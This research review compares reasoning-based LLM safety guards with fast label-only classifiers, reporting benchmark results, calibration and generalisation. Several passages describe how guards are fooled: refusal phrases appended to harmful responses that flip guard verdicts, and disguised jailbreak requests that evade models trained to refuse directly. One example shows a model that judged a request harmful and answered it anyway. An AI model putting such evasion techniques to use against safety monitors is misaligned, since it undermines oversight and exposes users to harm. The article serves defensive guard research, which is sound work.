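LeanGuard, with 395 million parameters, scored 82.90, slightly more than the published GuardReasoner models with 1 billion (82.05) and 3 billion (82.50) parameters. LeanGuard is an encoder, a model that reads text in both directions and outputs labels instead of more text, so we can't attribute its lead to the lack of reasoning. But its score shows that a much smaller model can match these reasoning guards on standard tests.

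The study has three main limits:

- **Small models.** The controlled comparison covers only the 1.24-billion-parameter Llama and the smaller T5. Na extends the conclusion to 3 billion parameters, but the results include no label-only guard of that size on the same base.
- **One training recipe.** All the reasoning came from GuardReasoner's training data. A guard that learned to reason in another way might gain more.
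- **Short standard tests.** LeanGuard matched the smaller GuardReasoner even when it could read only the first 512 tokens of a case. Benchmarks like these may simply be too easy to reward reasoning, as Na acknowledges.

Later results from larger models and another training method support the same conclusion. In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4 as a guard that works both with and without written reasoning. Because it was trained in both modes, neither suffers from a mismatch between training and use. Part of the training also directly rewarded useful reasoning. When the guard chose to reason about a case, the researchers also sampled a verdict without reasoning. The reward was 1.5 if only the verdict with reasoning was right and −1.25 if only the verdict without it was right.

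AdaGuard's average F1 on five standard benchmarks was 89.8 without reasoning and 90.0 with it. Reasoning raised its score by 4.4 points on XSTest, which includes many harmless prompts that look harmful, and lowered it by 3.3 on SORRY-Bench. It also increased the average time per case from 2.6 seconds to 11.6. In the same tests, the 8-billion-parameter DynaGuard scored 84.0 without reasoning and 84.8 with it.

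Longer reasoning did not help either. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard always reasons, at low, medium or high effort. Kazemi Rad and colleagues measured its average F1 as 91.2 at low effort (about 200 tokens per case), 90.6 at medium (570) and 82.8 at high (1,600). The drop at high effort is so large that some of it may come from answers that ran too long or broke the required format. *GMP* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation, found a similar drop in DeepSeek-v3.1, a general-purpose model, whose macro-F1 fell from 0.57 to 0.47 when the researchers turned its reasoning on. They suggest that excessive reasoning led the model away from the literal wording of the rules.

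### Does the verdict come before the reasoning?

One explanation for these ties is that the guard's verdict is already fixed before it starts to write, and the reasoning only justifies it. Na argues for this explanation, partly on the basis of information theory. Let X be the message, Y its true label and R the guard's reasoning. The guard produces R from X, so someone who already has X can learn nothing more about Y from R:

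I(Y; R | X) = 0

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much R reduces the uncertainty about Y once X is known.

This is correct, but it doesn't show that reasoning is useless. The same equation holds for long multiplication. The partial products of 12 × 34 contain no information that isn't already in the two numbers, yet writing them down makes the answer easier to compute. Na accepts this point and turns to measurements of what the guard's reasoning does.

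If reasoning changes the verdict a guard would have given directly in a share ε of cases, it can correct at most that share of verdicts, and it may also make some correct verdicts wrong. To estimate ε, Na had the guard write new reasoning several times for the same message and took a majority vote. The verdict changed for 5.08% of messages.

However, this test compares one piece of reasoning with another, while ε depends on comparing reasoning with no reasoning. Someone who multiplies 12 by 34 on paper five times will probably get 408 every time, but may not get it without the paper. We would expect stable verdicts whether the reasoning had no effect or worked reliably.

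Na's other measurement is more informative. Na trained a probe to predict the verdict from the guard's internal state at the end of its reasoning, then applied it to earlier states. The probe's average confidence that the message was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start and at the end. The verdict therefore seems to be present in the guard's internal state early on. But the average would also stay flat if increases in some cases cancelled out decreases in others.

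If the reasoning does follow the verdict, the training data are a likely cause. GuardReasoner was trained on explanations that GPT-4o wrote after being given the verdicts, so it saw many examples of justifying a verdict and few, if any, of changing one.

Chat models show a similar pattern when they decide whether to answer a request. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested four reasoning models. A probe on the internal state at the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%. (Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on refusals and on answers, so guessing gives 50%.) The word at that position barely helped predict the outcome. After the first fifth of the reasoning, different continuations rarely led to different outcomes.

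Ri and colleagues also compared the models with reasoning turned on and off, which is the comparison that ε requires. Reasoning changed the majority outcome for 3% to 30% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. But no model both answered more harmless requests and refused more harmful ones with reasoning on. Some answered more of both kinds, and another refused more of both.

A probe may be able to read a verdict from a model's early internal state even if that state doesn't determine the final answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tested whether it does by shifting language models' internal states along the direction a probe had found. This changed the models' final answers, and some of the reasoning they wrote for their new, wrong answers contained false premises or didn't support the conclusion. These models were not guards, but the experiment shows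 that an early internal state can affect the answer and that a model can write reasoning to fit that answer.

Reasoning sometimes overturns a direct verdict. Chegini and colleagues compared the safety verdicts of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, it wrongly flagged 1,095 harmless messages. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of these and wrongly flagged only 63 others that it had previously cleared. Yet the untrained Llama 3's accuracy across all the safety benchmarks fell from 80.0% to 77.7%, so reasoning must also have made it miss many harmful messages. As with the chat models, reasoning changed the balance between the two kinds of error without improving the overall result.

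For guards trained like GuardReasoner, the reasoning probably follows the verdict in most familiar cases. The evidence is weaker for guards trained in other ways, and none of these experiments specifically tests novel cases.

### What reasoning does to confidence

An operator who wants very few false alarms needs a score that ranks messages well, and written reasoning can make that ranking worse.

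Chegini and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 guard on GuardReasoner's data. Reasoning raised its accuracy from about 77% to 80.6% but cut its recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 40.0% to 13.8%. They scored each input by the probability of "Unsafe" relative to "Safe" at the point where the guard gave its verdict.

With reasoning, most of these scores were close to 0 or 1, even when the verdict was wrong. A formula helps to show why. The probability of a verdict y for a message x is an average over all the reasoning r that the guard might write:

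P(y | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(y | x, r)

In use, the guard writes only one piece of reasoning, r, and its score is P(y | x, r). If r concludes that a message breaks the policy, the next word is almost certain to be "Unsafe". The score then measures how clearly the reasoning reached a conclusion, not how likely that conclusion is to be right. It leaves out P(r | x), which contains the guard's uncertainty about which conclusion it would reach.

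A guard without reasoning might score the request for a named woman's address at 0.95 and the harmless question about removing one's own address from people-search sites at 0.7. At a threshold of 0.5 it wrongly flags the harmless question, but raising the threshold to 0.8 fixes the mistake. A reasoning guard that makes the same mistake might score both at 0.99, and then no threshold would separate them.

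At its default threshold, the reasoning version of the trained Llama 3 caught 76.9% of harmful messages and wrongly flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. If every score had been exactly 0 or 1, the only way to reach a 1% false-positive rate would have been to keep about one flag in fifteen at random, which would have reduced recall to about 5%. Actual recall at that rate was 13.8%, so the scores still contained some information about which flags were more likely to be right, but not much.

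Sampling the reasoning many times and counting the verdicts would give a more graded score but take many times the compute. It would help only where the verdicts disagree, and Na found that few of them change.

Chegini and colleagues also tracked the score as the model reasoned. For one harmless message, the estimated probability of being unsafe rose from 9% to 99%. The average over all false alarms rose similarly, but some rise was inevitable because the researchers had selected cases that ended with a wrong "unsafe" verdict. Scores across all cases clustered near 0 and 1, which is stronger evidence that reasoning makes the model overconfident.

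Models without guard training showed the same trade-off to varying degrees. The table gives Chegini and colleagues' results for five of them on nine sets of prompts and responses. For "Combined", the researchers averaged the scores from the two modes.

| Model | Accuracy: direct | Accuracy: reasoning | Accuracy: combined | Recall at 1%: direct | Recall at 1%: reasoning | Recall at 1%: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
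| Llama 3, 1 billion | 54.5% | 65.8% | 67.2% | 21.7% | 3.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 80.0% | 77.7% | 79.0% | 31.8% | 29.5% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 78.6% | 78.9% | 79.2% | 33.5% | 21.7% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 79.4% | 81.9% | 81.8% | 32.6% | 30.4% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 80.5% | 81.8% | 82.2% | 36.1% | 24.1% | 33.0% |

Every model had better recall at the strict threshold when it gave its verdict without reasoning, but the gap was only about 2 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen. Training Llama on GuardReasoner's data widened its gap to 26 points, because recall rose without reasoning and fell by more than half with reasoning. The explanations in that data always support the given label, which may have taught the model to reach every conclusion with certainty.

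Some datasets are exceptions. At the strict threshold, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model caught 28.9% of harmful responses in HarmBench with reasoning and 13.2% without. It also did better with reasoning on the WildGuard prompts (52.3% against 44.3%).

The largest exception comes from a related task, checking whether an answer is faithful to a source text. On questions about COVID-19, the reasoning model QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unfaithful answers with reasoning and 26.6% without. Its false-positive rate with reasoning was 2.4% before any adjustment, so it made few confident mistakes that could interfere with detection. Overconfidence does the most harm when the operator wants far fewer false alarms than the guard gives by default.

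Combining the two modes recovers most of what each one loses. For the 7-billion Qwen, the combination beat both modes on both measures. For the 32-billion version, it had the best accuracy, but its recall was 3 points lower than that of direct verdicts. On the COVID-19 questions, it caught 79.2% of unfaithful answers. The combination still needs written reasoning for every case, so it saves no time.

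Other remedies helped less. Chegini and colleagues told QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. This raised its recall with reasoning on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1%, but verdicts without reasoning still did better overall. When the model was asked to state its confidence as a number, reasoning raised recall from 10.0% to 15.5%, still well below the 30.6% from word probabilities without reasoning.

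Na found that, at a 1% false-positive rate, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful cases and a reasoning guard caught 10.1%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, but the gap is about as large as the one in the trained Llama.

### The cost of removing the reasoning

On familiar cases, a guard trained to give direct verdicts seems to lose at most about a point of F1 compared with a reasoning guard of the same size, and sometimes loses nothing. General-purpose models that haven't been trained as guards can lose much more, as GPT-4o and the smallest Llama did. A guard trained to reason can also lose much more when it has to answer without reasoning, unless its training prepares it for the change.

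In return, the operator gets a much faster guard and usually a more useful score. For a service that must avoid blocking many ordinary users, the better score matters more than a point of F1.

These figures apply to distillation with the reservation that LeanGuard and the other label-only guards learned from the labels in the datasets, whereas a distilled guard may learn from a reasoning teacher's verdicts, including its mistakes. Na tested the effect of wrong labels on LeanGuard by changing some labels at random. Its F1 fell from 83.04 to 82.16 with 10% of the labels corrupted, and to 80.56 with 30%. This suggests that a student could tolerate occasional mistakes by its teacher.

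A teacher's mistakes are unlikely to be random, though. If it wrongly flags every question about removing one's own home address, the student will learn that mistake as a rule. The student would then agree perfectly with the teacher on those questions, and only labels from people who know the policy would reveal the problem.

Guards that read images as well as text may lose a little more without reasoning. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compared a label-only guard with 2 billion parameters to a reasoning guard with 3 billion, trained on the same collection. The label-only guard was slightly better at judging responses (F1 of 77.31 against 76.56) but worse at judging prompts (75.91 against 78.71), and most of the gap on prompts came from images.

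Na suspects the cause is how well each guard processes the image, not the missing reasoning. The reasoning guard directed only about 6% of its attention to the image when giving its verdict, and new reasoning changed just 7.8% of its verdicts on images. The experiment can't confirm this explanation because the guards have different base models. On text prompts, the reasoning guard led by only about a point, and Na says its advantages are clearest on prompts with ambiguous intent.

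## What happens on cases unlike the training data?

A guard that gives direct verdicts does nearly as well as a reasoning guard on familiar cases, but this doesn't show how the two compare on unfamiliar ones. A fast classifier that agrees with its teacher on almost every past message may still have learned a different rule.

### Why agreement on past messages is not enough

Suppose that messages come in several kinds, such as requests for a named person's address or questions about holiday photos. The overall disagreement between teacher and student is a weighted sum over the kinds:

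overall disagreement = Σ (share of messages of that kind) × (disagreement on that kind)

Suppose a service gets 100,000 messages a month, and 100 of them are like the photo request in the home-address example. The reasoning guard flags all 100, and the fast classifier allows them all. The two guards also differ on 900 of the other 99,900 messages, so they agree on 99% overall. If the classifier had got every photo request right, they would have agreed on 99.1%, a difference the operator would hardly have noticed. Spot checks might not help, because a random sample of 1,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing no photo requests.

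More generally, if two guards disagree on a share ε of all messages, they may disagree on up to ε/s of the messages of a kind that makes up a share s of traffic. If s is at most ε, they may disagree on every message of that kind. A 99% agreement rate therefore doesn't limit how often a guard fails on any kind of message that makes up 1% of traffic or less. The problem shows in the agreement rate only when that kind of message becomes common. If photo requests grew to 5% of messages, agreement would fall to about 94%.

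A classifier can reach 99% by relying on surface features, such as the words "home address", if nearly all harmful requests in past traffic contain them. Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning. The model learns a feature that predicts the labels in its training data but isn't the reason the labels are right.

This argument shows only that a loss is possible. The teacher also learned from past examples and may have shortcuts of its own. Distillation causes a loss on novel cases only if the teacher handles them better than the student does.

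### A shortcut that reasoning guards also learned

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that guards that judge a model's responses can learn a shortcut of treating anything that sounds like a refusal as safe, even when harmful content follows. They can learn this because developers often collect harmless responses from models that refuse harmful requests, and harmful responses from models that comply. In WildGuardMix, a widely used training set, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled "unharmful", as are more than 99% of refusals in GuardReasoner's training data.

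To test for the shortcut, Feng and colleagues added short refusal phrases to otherwise unchanged harmful responses. The table gives the share of harmful responses for which at least one of three phrases changed the guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful. Three unrelated or neutral sentences served as a control.

| Guard | Training data | Trained on reasoning | Refusal phrases | Control sentences |
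|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7 billion) | WildGuardMix | no | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner (1 billion) | several sets, including WildGuardMix | yes | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner (8 billion) | the same | yes | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard (8 billion) | Aegis 2.0 | no | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning (4 billion) | Aegis 2.0 with reasoning | yes | 4.9% | 3.6% |

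Reasoning may have given GuardReasoner some protection, since WildGuard did worse, but the two guards also have different training data and base models. Training data seems to have mattered more than reasoning. Aegis 2.0 includes 5,200 synthetic safe responses, many of which explain the possible harm or steer the conversation elsewhere instead of simply refusing. The two guards trained on it reacted to refusal phrases only slightly more than to control sentences, whether or not they had learned to reason.

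Feng and colleagues also compared small and large versions of each of three guards, and the small versions were more vulnerable by 6 to 7.5 points on average. Shrinking a guard may therefore make it more vulnerable to a shortcut, even if the training data stays the same.

Ordinary benchmarks don't reveal the problem. Feng and colleagues found and suppressed a small set of internal components that contributed to the shortcut in each of seven guards. The average rate at which stock phrases caused the guards to fail dropped from 16.4% to 3.4%, while scores on unaltered responses stayed about the same.

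### Arguing both sides before deciding

A reasoning guard might avoid shortcuts if it looked for evidence against its first impression. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes ARBITER, a guard built to do this. It generates an argument for the most plausible harmless reading of a message, then one for the most plausible harmful reading, and compares them. For the photo request, the harmless reading might be that the user wants to visit a pretty street, and the harmful one that the user wants to find the woman's home. The comparison could then take into account that several of the pictures show the view from her front step.

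The base model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, writes its own training examples, using up to 24 tokens for each reading and 40 for the comparison. It writes them without the correct label, which GPT-4o had when it wrote GuardReasoner's examples.

The researchers then train the same model on these examples together with the true labels. Standard training averages the loss over all tokens, so a one-word label counts for little beside dozens of tokens of reasoning. ARBITER's training averages the loss within each part of the output and then combines the parts:

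loss = label + evidence + 0.5 × winner + 0.2 × alignment + 0.1 × (reasoning + formatting)

The evidence lists the words that make the message unsafe, and the winner is the reading that matches the true label. The alignment term pushes the model's internal state during the comparison toward its state for the correct reading.

ARBITER's verdicts don't always follow from its written comparisons. Two people checked 200 examples and found that the verdict matched the comparison in about 85% of them. The comparison reached the right answer in about 80%, but ARBITER's error rates on the full test set imply that its verdicts were right about 86% of the time. Some of the judgement apparently takes place outside the written text, so removing the text may do less harm than one would expect.

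### Two readings in 32 latent tokens

Later the same year, Islam and colleagues distilled ARBITER into a guard called LR-GUARD. It uses the same base model but replaces ARBITER's written text with 32 learned tokens: 8 for the harmless reading, 8 for the harmful reading and 16 for the comparison. The tokens are the same for every message, but their internal states depend on the message because they come after it in the input. The model processes the message and the tokens in one pass, then writes the winning reading, the label and the evidence.

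Its loss has five terms:

loss = alignment + KL + winner + output + reconstruction

The alignment term compares the student's internal states with the teacher's:

alignment = Σ [1 − cos(hᵢ, zᵢ)]

The sum has one term for each of the two readings and one for the comparison. In each term, hᵢ summarizes the teacher's hidden states while it writes that part, and zᵢ summarizes the student's hidden states at the matching latent tokens. When the two vectors point the same way, their cosine is 1 and the term is zero. CoLaGuard's latent steps had no teacher hidden states to match.

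The KL term moves the student's label probabilities towards the teacher's. The winner and output terms train the student on the true label and evidence, and the reconstruction term trains a separate module to recover the teacher's reasoning from the latent tokens. When the teacher's verdict is wrong, training drops the KL term and the alignment of the comparison so that the student doesn't copy the wrong conclusion. It also cuts the weight on the two readings to a quarter.

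The table gives F1 scores averaged over three training runs. Italics mark tests that come from the same dataset as the training examples.

| Training data | Guard | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | ARBITER | *87.23* | 84.23 | 71.81 |
| Aegis 2.0 | LR-GUARD | *88.00* | 82.91 | 70.38 |
| WildGuardMix | ARBITER | 81.85 | *89.10* | 67.98 |
| WildGuardMix | LR-GUARD | 82.28 | *88.87* | 69.25 |
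| ToxicChat | ARBITER | 78.86 | 73.39 | *82.30* |
| ToxicChat | LR-GUARD | 79.36 | 73.80 | *83.69* |

LR-GUARD scores higher than its teacher on four of the six out-of-domain tests and 1.3 and 1.4 points lower on the other two. Both guards average 76.3 across the six. Both losses are at least twice the standard deviation between LR-GUARD's runs, but only one of the four gains is that large, so counting wins slightly overstates LR-GUARD's performance.

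Both losses occurred after training on Aegis 2.0, and they seem to come from false alarms. In single runs on ToxicChat, LR-GUARD missed fewer harmful prompts than ARBITER (14% versus 22%) but wrongly flagged more harmless ones (4.4% versus 3.0%). The pattern on WildGuardMix was similar. The student may simply have become quicker to flag, which an operator could partly correct by moving the threshold.

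Testing on a different dataset caused far more errors than removing the written reasoning. After training on ToxicChat, the teacher and the student both missed more than a third of the harmful prompts in WildGuardMix. After training on WildGuardMix, both flagged about 40% of the harmless prompts in Aegis 2.0, perhaps because the two datasets have different standards for what counts as harmful. Written reasoning did not prevent the teacher from making these errors.

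It is also unclear how unfamiliar these test prompts are. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) compared the vocabulary of the three datasets. Most test prompts share few words with any training prompt from another dataset, but about 10% of the Aegis 2.0 test prompts use nearly the same words as a prompt in WildGuardMix's training set. Even a prompt with entirely new words may not be a novel case.

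LR-GUARD showed no sign of a large loss on two harder tests. It caught 96.7% of the disguised harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, and ARBITER caught 96.2%. Both guards were trained on WildGuardMix, which already contains disguised prompts, so WildJailbreak was not wholly new to them. CoLaGuard had fallen about 8 points of F1 behind its written counterpart on examples from WildJailbreak. On XSTest, LR-GUARD wrongly flagged 4.0% of the harmless prompts that look harmful and ARBITER flagged 4.8%, but LR-GUARD missed slightly more of the harmful prompts (4.5% against 3.0%).

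Islam and colleagues also swapped the internal states at the latent tokens between messages, a test that has not yet been run on CoLaGuard. States from a message with the same label generally made LR-GUARD more confident in the correct verdict, and states from a message with the opposite label generally made it less confident. The latent tokens therefore affect the verdict, but the swaps would have these effects even if the tokens held only a rough guess at the label and nothing about the two readings.

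### Smaller guards on other datasets

The LEG classifiers, which Islam and Surdeanu also built, lose more than LR-GUARD does. They are encoders, like LeanGuard, and label a message and mark its unsafe words without reasoning. The largest has 304 million parameters. The table compares guards trained on WildGuardMix, including a version of ARBITER's base model trained to output only the label and evidence.

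| Guard | Parameters | WildGuardMix | Aegis 2.0 | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEG, extra small | 22 million | 83.3 | 81.6 | 47.6 |
| LEG, base | 86 million | 86.9 | 82.1 | 55.3 |
| LEG, large | 304 million | 87.7 | 81.6 | 61.7 |
| Llama 3.1, no reasoning | 8 billion | 88.0 | 81.7 | 71.9 |
| ARBITER | 8 billion | 89.1 | 81.9 | 68.0 |

The large LEG trails ARBITER by 1.4 points on WildGuardMix and by 6.3 on ToxicChat, which is less like the training data. LEG probably scored lower on ToxicChat because it is about 26 times smaller and learned less before its guard training, though its architecture also differs. Its lack of written reasoning can't explain the low score, because the Llama guard without reasoning scored higher on ToxicChat than either of them. The 6.3-point gap is only a rough estimate, since LEG's ToxicChat scores had a standard deviation of 3.1 points between runs.

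The smallest LEG model scores 4 points lower than the large version on WildGuardMix and 14 points lower on ToxicChat. Scores on Aegis 2.0 barely change with model size, perhaps partly because it overlaps with WildGuardMix.

Shrinking ARBITER also lowers its scores more on other datasets than on the one it was trained on. Islam and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter version on each of the three datasets. Compared with the 8-billion-parameter version, its average F1 was 2 points lower on tests from the training dataset and more than 5 points lower on the others. Over half of the larger drop comes from training on ToxicChat and testing on Aegis 2.0, where the score fell from 80 to 60.

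### Taking away only the reasoning

Islam and colleagues also trained ARBITER's base model on each of the three datasets, with different outputs and losses. This experiment comes close to isolating how written reasoning affects performance on other datasets. The table shows average F1. "Simple reasoning" means reasoning through the decision without arguing both sides.

| Output | Loss | Same dataset (3 tests) | Other datasets (6 tests) |
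|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | standard | 84.4 | 75.3 |
| Simple reasoning | standard | 74.5 | 67.3 |
| Both readings | standard | 77.6 | 71.3 |
| Simple reasoning | ARBITER's | 86.4 | 75.1 |
| Both readings | ARBITER's | 86.0 | 76.8 |

With the standard loss, reasoning made the guard worse on both familiar and unfamiliar datasets. The guard without reasoning beat the one that argued both sides in five of the six out-of-domain tests. With ARBITER's loss, the guard that argued both sides beat the one without reasoning in five of the six, by an average of 1.5 points.

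No guard without reasoning was tested with ARBITER's loss, which added 5 to 8 points to the out-of-domain scores of the reasoning guards. A guard without reasoning would probably gain less because it writes less text, but it still writes evidence and formatting that dilute the label's weight in the standard loss. A gain of 1.5 points would erase ARBITER's lead. The comparison between simple reasoning and arguing both sides is easier to interpret because the loss is the same. It suggests that arguing both sides adds 1.7 points on other datasets and nothing on the training dataset.

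Better reasoning examples might make a bigger difference. *Safety Through Reasoning* trained the same Llama model on WildGuardMix with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model. In the comparison by Islam and colleagues, the resulting guard scored 83.8 on Aegis 2.0, about 2 points above their own guard without reasoning. But *Safety Through Reasoning* updated all of the model's weights, while Islam and colleagues trained only small added modules.

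### Models that learn to refuse directly

The strongest evidence that reasoning helps on unfamiliar prompts comes from models that answer users, not from guards. In 2024, OpenAI researchers led by Melody Guan introduced deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of safety policies and trains it to reason about them before answering. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared this general type of reasoning with the more common method of training a model to refuse harmful requests immediately.

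The researchers trained Llama 3.1 models on 5,000 harmful and 30,000 ordinary requests. One version learned from direct refusals written by GPT-4o. The other learned from responses in which GPT-4o followed written guidelines to reason through each request and then refuse the harmful ones. The researchers removed the guidelines from the training prompts, so the model had to learn to reason that way without being prompted. They tested both versions on plain harmful requests and on four kinds of disguised request that were not in the training data. The table gives the share of requests that got a harmful answer.

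| Test | 8 billion, direct refusal | 8 billion, reasoning | 70 billion, direct refusal | 70 billion, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 3.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Disguised requests (average) | 61% | 16% | 69% | 15% |

The two kinds of training gave nearly the same results on plain requests, but their results differed by about 50 points on disguised ones. Making the model larger did not close this gap.

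Wang and colleagues argue that direct refusal teaches a shortcut. In the model's internal states, plain harmful requests stood clearly apart from ordinary ones, but disguised requests were mixed in with the ordinary ones. They relate this to an informal bound from research on moving a model between datasets:

error on new cases ≲ error on training cases + distance between the two in the model's internal states + a remainder that depends on the model

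Training a model to refuse directly makes its error on training cases small but leaves the distance between those cases and unfamiliar ones large. The version that reasoned clearly separated most disguised requests from ordinary ones.

They also argue that the direct version already had the knowledge needed to refuse. When they sampled 64 answers to each disguised request and counted the attack as a failure if any answer was safe, the attack success rate on the smaller model fell from 61% to 18%. This test is lenient, because a model that refuses at random only 5% of the time would refuse at least once in 64 tries about 96% of the time. The result shows that the model could sometimes refuse, but not that it detected the danger each time.

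Reasoning was not enough by itself, either. In a smaller experiment, training a model to reason step by step cut the success rate of one kind of disguise only from 31.5% to 30%. In one example, the model wrote that the request was harmful and then answered it anyway. Adding instructions to evaluate its own reasoning lowered the rate to 11%, and requiring the final answer to follow from that evaluation lowered it to 4.5%.

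Other models resisted disguised requests without reasoning. Wang and colleagues tested two methods that directly alter a model's internal states during training. On the disguise that was hardest for the reasoning model, models trained with these methods let through 4% and 2% of requests, compared with 26% for the reasoning model built on the same base. The model with the 2% rate also refused too many harmless requests, scoring 80% on XSTest compared with the reasoning model's 92%. Still, a fast model can learn to handle disguised requests if its training targets the internal states that lead it to mistake them for ordinary ones.

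A guard may be less prone to the failure Wang and colleagues found, because it only judges the text and doesn't have to write an answer. Disguised requests also differ from novel cases. They usually ask for familiar kinds of harm in an unfamiliar form, whereas the wording of the photo request doesn't hide the harm.

### New prompts and unseen kinds of harm

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) is an independent comparison of specialised guards with large general-purpose models. It introduced BELLS, a benchmark of 990 plain prompts and more than 5,000 disguised ones, drawn from many sources. The evaluators simply asked each general model whether a prompt was harmful. GPT-4 and several other general models scored higher overall than all five specialised products in the main comparison. Some of the products recognised known styles of attack but caught almost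 no plain harmful requests.

The gap varied with the kind of harm. GPT-4 caught every harmful request in the privacy category, while Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 43%. In the expert advice category, GPT-4 caught 30% and Llama Guard 4 caught 47%. Requests for medical or legal advice don't sound harmful, so a model asked only whether a request is "harmful" is unlikely to flag them unless it is also given the policy.

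These results don't show the value of written reasoning, because Mariaccia and colleagues left chain-of-thought reasoning out of the evaluation, so the general models were also giving quick verdicts. The general models' advantage probably came from their size and broader knowledge. NVIDIA's NeMo, which scored best of the five specialised products, was an older general model, GPT-3.5, with a detailed prompt.

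The gap on plain requests closed within a year. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 newer systems. On ordinary content moderation, the best specialised guards caught 93% to 96% of harmful material, as much as the best general models. Specialised guards also typically ran about five times faster. But general models still had the higher median detection rate on three of the four jailbreak datasets, which contain disguised requests.

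BELLS-O is a good check on whether guards have merely memorized public test sets, because it uses about 30 new handwritten prompts for most kinds of harm and paraphrases the machine-written ones. But it includes only clear violations, not borderline cases. A newly written request for someone's home address tests whether a guard can handle new wording, which is not what the photo request tests.

Islam and Surdeanu came closer to testing novel cases. They chose four topics at random from WildGuardMix, deleted every training example about them, and trained the base version of LEG on the rest.

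| Topic | F1 with the topic in training | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

An 86-million-parameter classifier with no reasoning could recognise three kinds of harm that it had not trained on. It probably learned a general idea of harm from related topics, since examples of cyberattacks and hate speech often show hostile intent. Copyright violations are different because a request for the full text of a novel, for example, contains no threat or obvious victim and is harmful only because it breaks a rule. The classifier's recall on copyright fell from about 77% to 45%, assuming the tests for each topic contain only harmful prompts, as the labels suggest.

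*Poly-Guard* (2025) found a similar contrast when it tested guards on cases based on Instagram's policies. Their average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech but only 0.273 for identity misrepresentation, which depends more on who is writing than on what they write. *Poly-Guard* suggests that such risks may be underrepresented in the guards' training.

None of these studies removes only the written reasoning from a guard and tests it on novel cases. The experiment with ARBITER's base model removes the reasoning and tests on other datasets, but many of the prompts in them ask for familiar kinds of harm. The experiment on withheld topics uses novel cases but has no reasoning guard to compare with LEG. A fairly simple experiment could combine the two by removing a topic such as copyright from the training data, training ARBITER and a guard without reasoning on the same base model with the same loss,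 and comparing how much each one's performance drops. Repeating the test with the policy text in the input would show whether a guard that misses requests on that topic lacks the reasoning or just the rule.

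## Can a fast classifier apply a new rule or explain its decision?

The small LEG classifier that missed copyright violations had seen no examples of them in training and had no policy text to read. A guard that reads the policy with each case can use a rule even without examples. Suppose the company in the home-address example adds a second rule against helping anyone find where a private person works. If it uses a policy-reading guard, it can add the rule to the policy, and the guard can apply it to the next message. A classifier trained on the old policy will probably keep allowing many such requests until developers collect labelled examples and retrain it.

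Dropping a rule causes the opposite problem. If the company starts serving lawyers and decides to let them look up addresses to deliver court papers, the classifier will keep flagging those lookups.

A fast guard may also lose the written reasoning that people consult when they want to know why it flagged something.

### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 as an open version of an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by giving it policies and content to label, and rewarding it when its judgements matched those of human experts. GuardReasoner, by contrast, learned to imitate reasoning written by GPT-4o. OpenAI can update Safety Reasoner's policies faster than it could retrain a classifier, so it often launches a product with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks.

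OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which the guard model gets several policies at once. An answer counts as correct only if the model gives the right label under every policy. The paper also reports F1 scores on two public datasets.

| Model | All policies right | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
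| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The 46.3% score is low partly because a test counts as correct only if the model gets every policy in it right. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies each test included. If there were five, and errors on them were independent, 46.3% would mean getting each one right about 86% of the time, and the original gpt-oss model's 32.5% would mean about 80%. Both models reason in writing, so the gap between them comes from the additional training. Even a large reasoning model makes many mistakes when applying a policy it has been given.

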